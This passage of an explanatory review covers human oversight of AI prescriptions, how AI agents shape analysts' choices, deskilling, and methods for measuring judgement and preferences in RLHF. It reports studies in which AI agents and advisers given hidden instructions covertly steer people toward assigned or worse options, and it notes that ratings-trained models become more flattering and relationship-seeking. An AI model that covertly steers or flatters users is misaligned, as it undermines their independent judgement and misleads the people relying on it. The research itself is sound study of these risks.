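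The first stage also can't show how well the physician reviews. If she approves all 100 prescriptions, the AI may have made no mistakes, or she may have missed some. The state could find out which by asking a second physician to treat the same cases without seeing the AI's choice, or by adding a few fictitious patients with deliberate errors in their prescriptions.

Weekly samples are better at detecting a sudden fault than a rare mistake. Suppose the acne system issued 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 10% of them, about the same share as in the Doctronic pilot. If a software update made 50 a week unsuitable, she would almost certainly see at least one in the first week. If only one a week were unsuitable, the first would appear in her sample after about ten weeks on average. By then she might also be paying less attention, or have come to prefer the treatments the AI tends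 to prescribe.

Some errors could escape all three stages. If a patient leaves out an allergy, the physician reviewing the record can't see it either. Side effects may appear weeks later, after oversight has moved to a looser stage. If physicians check only the prescriptions the AI issues, they won't find patients it wrongly turned away, which is another form of the missing-outcome problem.

Green recommends that evidence and public review come before a government adopts an algorithm, and Utah's approach reverses that order. The Utah Department of Commerce describes its agreements with AI companies as 12-month tests that temporarily remove regulatory barriers in order to gather evidence, and says they aren't endorsements. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to raise concerns about the Doctronic agreement, which the state had already signed, according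 to the department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

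## How does working with AI change people's own judgement and skill?

A person can check an AI system's work independently only if she has views and skills of her own, and working with AI can change both. In a trial published in October 2026, professional analysts mostly adopted the method their AI agent favoured, even though a coin flip had decided which method it would favour. Other studies suggest that doctors may get worse at a task once AI starts helping with it, and that students can learn less when a chatbot helps with their exercises.

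### An agent whose advice depended on a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) had 50 analysts work for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs programs. All three researchers have ties to Anthropic. The analysts specialised in causal inference, which means working out what effect something had, often without data from an experiment. They knew the methods well but were new to the subject, farming.

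An imaginary farming cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and about 40% had signed up. The board would extend the service to everyone if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise end it. But the board hadn't said how to measure productivity. Each analyst therefore faced four choices, all with two defensible options. The Chinese technology site 新智元 (2026), in *现实版“思想钢印”*, gives the results for each:

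| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | harvest per hectare, or harvest per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | all farms equal, or larger farms count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | changes before and after farms joined, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Whose gains to estimate | farms that joined, or all members | 81% |

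Any of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. For each analyst and each choice, the researchers randomly picked an option for the agent to favour and told the agent in instructions hidden from the analyst. The agent had to make the strongest honest case for that option. It could not falsify data or hide unfavourable results, and it had to give way if the data clearly contradicted the option.

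Overall, the analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, even if every analyst had preferred the same option, because the coin would have picked that option half the time. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Assuming nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whatever the agent advised, and half of those choices matched the agent's by chance.

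In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at their data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. Registering late weakens that protection, though it's hard to see how any choice of analysis could turn a chance result into an effect of 72 points. The delay is a bigger concern for borderline results.

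The researchers also randomised the agent's position on the final recommendation, which was whether to extend or end the service. When the agent favoured extending it, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The registered estimate of the effect was 17 points (p = 0.069), so the difference could be due to chance. The agent also had no clear effect on whether analysts recommended a policy that contradicted their own estimate (23 points, p = 0.110).

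By then there may have been little left to argue about, since the estimate was either above or below the board's threshold. But the agent had already influenced the estimate. Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the options the agent had favoured on the four earlier choices alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating with new people.

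### Why this isn't over-reliance

The usual definition of over-reliance doesn't fit this trial, because neither option was wrong. An analyst could divide the harvest by hectares or by costs, and no later discovery about the farms would show that she had made a mistake. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore asked whether the choice depended on something that should have made no difference. The coin determined most of the choices, although it contained no information about farming or about what the board wanted.

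This may do no harm in a single analysis, because the board still gets a defensible answer, but it becomes a problem when many people use the same agent. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it what to favour, it picked the same four choices and the same recommendation in 91% of runs. If twenty analysts at different firms used it, most of their reports would probably agree, and a reader might take that as twenty independent judgements when it was closer to one. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Cornelißen points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors won't notice it, because the reports contain nothing incorrect.

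### Were the analysts persuaded, or did they not mind?

The trial can't show why an analyst followed the agent. The agent's argument may have convinced her, or she may have thought both options were fine and not worth arguing over, which would be sensible with only an hour to work. She may also never have noticed that there was a choice to make.

Some of the evidence suggests that analysts went along with the agent. On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its view before the analyst had stated one. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

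Indifference is a less convincing explanation for the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code and objected to two choices in the plan, and the analyst accepted its recommendation. But 38 cases is a small sample, and people can state a preference without caring much about it.

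A further trial could have the agent name its preferred option without giving reasons for some analysts, and argue for it as before with others. If both groups followed the agent equally often, its arguments weren't what persuaded them. Researchers could also give some analysts a human colleague whose opinions had been chosen by coin flip. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether an AI agent has more influence than a confident co-worker would.

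Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The agent in this trial had instructions to take sides, which probably made it more one-sided than usual. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

### What the analysts wrote afterwards

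After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option. They couldn't look back at their conversation with the agent, but they remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and nobody guessed that the researchers had assigned the agent's views.

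The analysts may not have been fooling themselves. People convinced by a good argument naturally give it as their reason, and the analysts were asked for their reasons, not where those reasons came from. But a manager who read these justifications could not have known how much of the thinking was the analyst's. Confidence ratings would not have helped either, since analysts who took the agent's option on all four choices rated their confidence in the result at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for those who departed from it at least once.

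People also misjudge what has influenced them without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, but the estate agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

People may not notice bad advice either, as long as the adviser seems helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser about an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse one, and some of these also used known persuasion techniques. Both kinds raised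 the odds that people preferred the worse option by roughly 5 to 8 times. In the financial decisions, 87% of people still called the misleading adviser helpful when it had only the hidden instructions, and 79% did when it also used persuasion techniques, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

### The analysts who worked without AI

Another 11 analysts chose to do the farming task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know who had used the agent found serious errors in method or code in 6 of those 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

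A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the agent may not have caused it. The 11 chose their own group, and people who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, motivation or familiarity with the software. With so few people, the true error rate without AI could plausibly be from about 23% to 83%.

If the agent does prevent errors, an employer may well want analysts to use it but still make the judgement calls themselves. The researchers suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own, but the trial tested neither idea. Given the 60% who switched after stating a preference, asking people first probably won't be enough if the agent then argues for only one side.

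### Biases that come back stronger

In the farming trial, influence went only from the agent to the analysts, but AI systems also learn from people. In experiments with 1,401 participants, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied what happens when a system learns a bias from one group and passes it on to another (*How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*).

In one experiment, people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy overall. They answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, although only half of the sets were. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. A program that can't distinguish the faces well will match its training data best by guessing the more common answer, so it greatly exaggerates a slight bias in the data.

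A second group of people then did the same task, but they saw the program's answer after giving their own and could change their minds. Before they had seen any of its answers, they chose "more sad" about half the time. While they worked with the program, this rose to about 56%, even in the answers they gave before seeing its answer for that set, so they had picked up the bias themselves rather than just copying its advice.

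Bias grew more when people interacted with AI than when they interacted with each other, because the program exaggerated the bias it had learned and people gave more weight to an AI's answers than to another person's. The answers influenced participants less when the researchers said a person had given them, according to The Debrief. People were often unaware of how much the AI had affected them.

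Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. But the experiment with faces covered only one cycle, from people to a program and back to people. The second group was at 56%, much closer to the first group's 53% than to the program's 65%. Whether the bias would keep growing depends on the data used to train the next program. Developers who test for a known bias can correct it before anyone uses the program.

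### Doctors after AI arrived

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

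The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, with the odds of finding a growth 31% lower than before. For a patient with a 28.4% chance, that would mean a fall to about 21.5%. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause.

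But the study did not randomly assign examinations to use AI. After the system arrived, doctors may have used it for the patients they thought most likely to have growths and examined the others without it. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the later period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, the detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than before the system arrived. Loss of skill could explain that only if it was large enough to outweigh the AI's help, whereas a change in the patients or the workload would lower the detection rate both with and without AI.

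The Decoder notes that the study also covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors. A stronger test would switch the AI off on randomly chosen days and follow the same doctors for a year or more. If their unaided detection rate fell steadily as they used the system more, and recovered after they practised without it, loss of skill would be the likely cause.

### Students and programmers who learn with AI

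AI may stop people from acquiring new skills. This is easier to study with randomised trials than the loss of existing skills, because researchers can teach people something new and test them soon afterwards.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey practise mathematics problems and then take an exam without help. One group practised with their notes and textbook, a second also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version of the chatbot that used their teachers' solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

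| | Practice score, compared with notes and textbook only | Exam score, compared with notes and textbook only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | no clear difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, and they did not think they had learned any less. The chatbot gave a correct answer only about half the time, so some of the harm may have come from its mistakes. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but students would also be more tempted to copy its answers. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial doesn't show whether the difference lasted.

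In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 working programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz on the library, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

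How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write most of the code generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain how the library worked, or asked questions about the code it had written, generally scored 65% or more. But people chose how to use it, and the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. To find out whether asking for explanations helps, researchers would have to assign people to do it.

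Both trials lasted hours, far less than the years it takes to learn a job. Over those years, AI may also change whom people learn from. According to Deseret News (2025), a senior engineer at Anthropic said that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but also thought AI could answer many of those questions faster and better.

### When it makes sense to let a skill go

People sometimes stop practising a skill because they no longer need it. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures in their heads, and their clients are no worse off. A lower score on a test taken without AI therefore doesn't show harm by itself. Whether the loss is harmful depends on how often people will have to work without AI and whether they need the skill to supervise it.

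Suppose an AI system raises a doctor's detection rate by 4 percentage points when it is running, but relying on it lowers her unaided rate by 6 points. She will find more growths overall than before if the system runs in more than 60% of her examinations. Patients she examines without it will still be worse off, though a hospital could reduce that loss by having her practise regularly unaided.

The need to supervise is harder to avoid. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying data science experience used the same AI agent to complete a hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

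Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code likewise found that people who knew the subject of a project succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors, and that coding skill mattered less. A biologist may therefore lose more by forgetting what a plausible result looks like than by forgetting how to write a sorting routine. Both studies compared people who already differed in expertise, so other differences between them may explain part of the results.

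### What people learn from AI

AI can also make people better at working without it. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, working with an accurate AI improved people's judgements, and working with a biased one distorted them.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professional players of the board game made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. The professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had played before. They couldn't consult a program during these games, so the improvement was their own. Some of it may have come from memorising a program's opening moves, which is a narrower skill than judging an unfamiliar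 position.

In a randomised trial at Harvard, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group exercises. They report in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* that students learned about twice as much with the tutor and typically spent less time on the lesson. The teachers wrote the tutor's instructions and gave it worked solutions, and the tutor took students through each problem one step at a time. The tests came right after the lessons, so they don't show how much the students remembered a month later.

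## How are people's judgement and values measured?

More than half of the analysts in the farming trial rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although a coin flip had largely decided the choices behind it. People often don't know what shaped their judgements, so researchers prefer to score decisions against a correct answer when there is one. When there isn't, researchers have to infer people's values from what they say and choose, and the result can depend on how the questions are asked.

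### Scoring a forecast

Counting correct answers ignores how sure people were. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, averages the squared gap between each stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a radiologist gives five patients an 80% chance of cancer, and four of them have it. She gives five others a 20% chance, and one has it. Her Brier score is the average squared gap between her estimates and the outcomes, counting cancer as 1 and no cancer as 0. Lower scores are better. She leaned the right way on eight patients, where the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. On the other two, the gap is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. Her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. A colleague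 who leans the same way as she does on every patient but always claims to be certain is right just as often, but scores 0.20 because of overconfidence.

A forecaster can't improve her expected score by misstating what she believes. If she thinks the chance is 80%, she expects a score of 0.16 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.20 if she says 60% or 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Paying participants by the same proper rule that researchers later use to judge them would avoid the mismatch that Hullman and colleagues found in 25 of 39 studies.

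The score also depends heavily on how common the event is. If 1 woman in 100 has cancer, a program that gives everyone a 1% chance scores about 0.01. That looks much better than 0.16, even though the program can't distinguish women who have cancer from those who don't. Comparing Brier scores is fair only when the forecasters faced the same cases.

### Telling cases apart and being ready to say yes

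Two radiologists can differ in how many cancers they find because one sees more, or because one is quicker to raise the alarm. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists borrowed from radar engineering in the 1950s, separates the two. It uses the hit rate $H$ (the share of cancers a radiologist flags) and the false alarm rate $F$ (the share of healthy scans she flags):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

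Here $z$ turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so $z(84.1\%)$ is 1 and $z(15.9\%)$ is −1. The quantity $d'$ measures her ability to tell cases apart, and $c$ measures her reluctance to say yes. The three radiologists below each read 1,000 scans, of which 10 show cancer, and each has a $d'$ of 2.

| Reluctance ($c$) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
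|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 6.9 | 66 |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 8.4 | 157 |
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 9.3 | 306 |

The third finds the most cancers but is no better at reading scans. To choose among them, a hospital has to judge how many false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer, which it can't determine by measuring $d'$.

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, detection rose from 73.8% to 80.5% while the false alarm rate stayed at 1.5%, so $d'$ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. This calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for healthy scans and cancers. If the widths differ, $d'$ can change when someone only becomes more cautious.

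### Which cues people use

Neither score shows how a person reached her judgement. For that, psychologists use the *lens model*, which grew out of work by Egon Brunswik in the 1940s and 1950s. The person can't see the truth directly and has to judge it through cues, as if through a lens. A loan officer can't see whether an applicant will repay, but she can see his income, his debts and how long he has had his job. Researchers fit one formula that predicts repayment from these cues and another that predicts her judgements from the same cues. The correlation between her judgements and the truth is then

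$$r = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ is how well the cues predict repayment, $R_s$ is how consistently she follows her own formula, and $G$ is how closely the two formulas agree. $C$ captures anything useful she picks up that isn't on the list of cues, such as how an applicant answered an awkward question.

Suppose $R_e$ is 0.8, $R_s$ is 0.7, $G$ is 0.9 and $C$ is zero. Her judgements then correlate 0.50 with the truth. A computer that applied her own formula with perfect consistency would reach 0.72. She would need a $C$ above about 0.5 to beat it. This helps to explain why formulas did so well against clinicians in the studies that Meehl collected.

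Researchers can include an AI's advice in the analysis as another cue, which gives a measure similar to weight of advice. But the method works less well when cues are correlated. If applicants with high incomes also tend to have held their jobs for longest, a person's past decisions can't show which of the two cues she uses. Researchers can invent applicants for whom the cues vary independently, but these applicants may be unlike anyone she would meet in practice.

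### How far judges differ on the same case

Researchers can measure how much a decision depends on who makes it by giving the same cases to several people without letting them confer. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call the variation between their answers *noise* in their 2021 book of that name. They report that executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

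Average squared error equals squared bias (how far the average judgement is from the truth) plus noise (the variance around that average). If the true risk is 20% and three doctors put it at 20%, 30% and 40%, the bias is 10 points, which squares to 100, and the noise is about 67. Researchers can measure noise without knowing the true risk, because it depends only on how much the judgements vary.

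People may agree only because they all followed the same AI agent, so low noise doesn't mean good judgement. On a judgement call, some variation may come from people weighing the same facts differently, which isn't necessarily an error.

### Can a machine predict what people will choose?

If a machine could predict people's choices, researchers could try out an experiment or an AI system on it before recruiting anyone. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced a model called Centaur for this purpose (unrelated to the chess teams of the same name). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people on tasks ranging from gambling to memory. They trained Centaur on data from 90% of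 the participants and tested it on the rest.

For each choice, Centaur received a record of what the participant had seen and done so far, and gave each option a probability. The researchers scored it by the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the participant's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised models built by psychologists for particular tasks scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. These scores mean that the models typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some experiments that were absent from its training, including a version of a familiar game with magic carpets instead of spaceships.

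Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person, however. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often, and the payout rates swap halfway through. People seldom switch machines, so a program that always predicts "same as last time" will be right on nearly every turn. But if that program played the game itself, it would never switch machines, even after the swap. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a similar game based on its own past choices. It adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all.

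Binz and colleagues had also run tests of this kind. In another gambling game, Centaur averaged 54.1 points when it played by itself, and people averaged 52.8. Namazova and colleagues found that people explored more in the same game when they had many turns left and that Centaur did not reproduce this, so similar average scores can evidently come from different ways of playing.

Critics also suspected that Centaur exploited patterns in the sequence of answers without using the task instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". A person would have obeyed, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices. Its predictions were less accurate than before, though still better than those of the specialised models.

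A broader test produced more favourable results. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and removed information from 27 experiments step by step. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers also hid what participants had seen and how their choices had turned out, the models did worse than guessing. Past choices alone therefore can't explain the models' accuracy across most of these tasks, although the models seem to rely little on the instructions.

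Accurate prediction still wouldn't explain how people think. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the university, and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet largely accept this and suggest using such a model more modestly, to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, and so how much a theory has left to explain. They trust those estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

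Ordinary chatbots are a worse substitute for participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. The training that turns a language model into a useful assistant made it slightly worse at predicting people's responses, and the gap was larger in newer models. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely changed how well it predicted that person's responses.

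### Four ways to find out what people value

Most of those experiments concern how people learn, remember and gamble. Finding out what people value is harder because there is no correct answer to compare their responses with.

Surveys are the cheapest method and can cover general principles, but asking whether an AI system should be honest and kind reveals little because nearly everyone will agree. The answers become informative only when people have to give up some honesty for more kindness, or the reverse.

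Dilemmas force people to choose between values. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT launched in 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and had them decide who would die. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied several things at once, such as the number of victims and their ages, so the researchers could estimate how much each mattered. Visitors tended to spare the larger group, and the young over the old. But they had to favour one group, and when Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let participants choose to treat people equally, most wanted cars to ignore age, sex and social status.

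An advantage of observing what people do is that they bear the consequences of their choices. But behaviour also reflects habit, mistakes and the options available, so a person may open an app forty times a day and wish she didn't.

Chatbot developers rely mainly on comparisons, in which a person reads two AI answers to the same question and picks the better one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), people often find this easier than scoring an answer out of ten, and do it more reliably.

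### Turning comparisons into scores

The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives it in its standard form. Each answer has a score $s$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

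$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose 75 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and 60 of 100 prefer B to C. The gap between the scores of A and B is then ln(75/25), or 1.10, and the gap between the scores of B and C is ln(60/40), or 0.41. Only the gaps matter, so we can set C's score to 0, which puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.50 (adding before rounding). The model predicts that 82% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

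A chatbot can produce far too many answers for people to compare them all, so developers use the comparisons they have to train a *reward model*, a program that reads an answer and estimates its score. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high estimated scores. This is the most common form of training from human feedback.

A score of 1.50 doesn't mean that A is any good, since three terrible answers could get the same three scores. The model also assumes that a single score per answer can account for every comparison, but no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says such cycles can happen when different features decide different comparisons. For example, people might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is much shorter.

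### How the question shapes the answer

Small changes in wording can change people's answers substantially. In a 1941 American poll by Donald Rugg, 46% of people said the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, but 62% said no when the question was whether it should allow them. The order of questions can also affect answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first.

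The layout of a response scale can influence people's answers, and researchers can partly guard against this by randomising it. In *Me vs. the machine?*, a study of advice from people and from AI, half the participants saw a preference for AI at the top of the scale and half saw it at the bottom. This stops the layout from biasing the average, though it may still have influenced each person's answer.

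A more serious possibility is that people had no settled preference before someone asked. In experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in 1971, people considered pairs of bets such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing each seem to reveal a preference, but the two preferences contradict each other. This is probably because naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering. People probably do the same when they compare two long answers about a subject they have never considered.

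An AI system can help construct people's preferences. If the farming cooperative had surveyed the analysts after the trial about the best measure of productivity, their answers would largely have reflected the coin flips. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a developer who aims only to satisfy expressed preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects what people want from one that has changed what they want.

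### When people's choices and their other aims diverge

People can sincerely approve of one thing and choose another. In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when choosing a car for themselves, respondents preferred one that would protect its passengers. A poll about morality would therefore support a different design than sales figures would.

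The same thing can happen with feedback on AI. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. *When AI Colludes* reports that, among conversations with feedback, these got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Users who leave feedback aren't typical, and the study couldn't confirm that anyone was harmed. But if the pattern is real, training on those thumbs-up would make such conversations more common.

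People's preferences can be reasonable even when they don't match performance scores. *Human–AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which people played a game with various AI partners. A partner's productivity was a poor predictor of how much people liked it, and they preferred partners that left them something meaningful to do. It is reasonable to want to contribute at work, though an employer might see this as a drawback, and accuracy scores don't measure whether people get to contribute.

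### Raters who disagree for good reasons

Two careful people may prefer different answers because they want different things, and averaging can hide this. Suppose 60 people find a blunt answer about a diagnosis slightly better than a gentle one, and 40 find it far worse. The Bradley-Terry model gives the blunt answer the higher score because it wins 60% of the comparisons. The data don't include how much worse the other 40 found it.

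The ranking can even depend on which other answers people saw. Suppose the same 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40, but A wins 60% of all its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. If people compare every pair equally often, the model ranks B first, although it would rank A first if C were not included.

This is an instance of a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, summarised in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026). A model that can't observe something preferences depend on, such as who the rater is, ranks answers by their average chance of winning a comparison rather than by how much people value them on average. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, so a developer who pools everyone's comparisons has chosen a voting system,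 perhaps without realising it.

According to a result by Qin and colleagues in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, developers can't identify the different types of rater from anonymous pairwise choices, however many they collect, and need people to rank at least three answers. Recording which rater made each judgement can also keep disagreement visible.

### Who gets asked

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each of its 68,371 ratings of AI responses to a profile of the person who gave it. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described themselves and how they wanted AI to behave, then talked to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects. The UK and US samples matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. But everyone spoke English and worked through an online platform, and the full sample leans towards white and Western people.

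Later datasets try to correct this. In the Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 66% of comparisons are in languages other than English. At least 10 people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree. The typical participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Language models tend to give similar answers, and people can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown, so the researchers deliberately made the candidate answers different from one another. *PLURAL* (2026), another multi-country collection, criticises PRISM as extremely Western and has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

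Two years after PRISM, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of its participants to find out whether their original ratings had captured what they wanted. Each person talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. People preferred a version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings to the original model. Training that also adapted to each person's own ratings added very little. This could mean people want much the same from a chatbot, but six or so conversations may be too few to learn what is distinctive about someone.

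The versions trained on ratings were also more flattering, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in conversations that lasted a few minutes. Kirk and colleagues worry about the effects over months or years, which their experiment could not measure.

In a repeat of the whole experiment, GPT-4o played each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four versions in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but they poorly predicted any individual's judgements and chose different topics to talk about. A developer might use them to choose between models, but not to find out what a particular person or minority wants.

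Some companies have asked the public about principles instead of individual answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot through Polis, an online platform for group deliberation, and the researchers trained a model to follow the resulting rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. With samples of this size, though, a group that makes up 1% of the population contributes about ten people.

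In a follow-up, OpenAI also collected people's reasons. Participants ranked several answers, then rated six criteria that an answer might meet on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. These ratings show when two people chose the same answer for opposite reasons, which comparisons alone do not.

### Are preferences values at all?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think preferences are the wrong thing to measure, so better samples won't fix the main problem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference only ranks two options, without showing why one is better. People form preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, so someone who knows only their preferences can't tell what they would prefer in a new situation.

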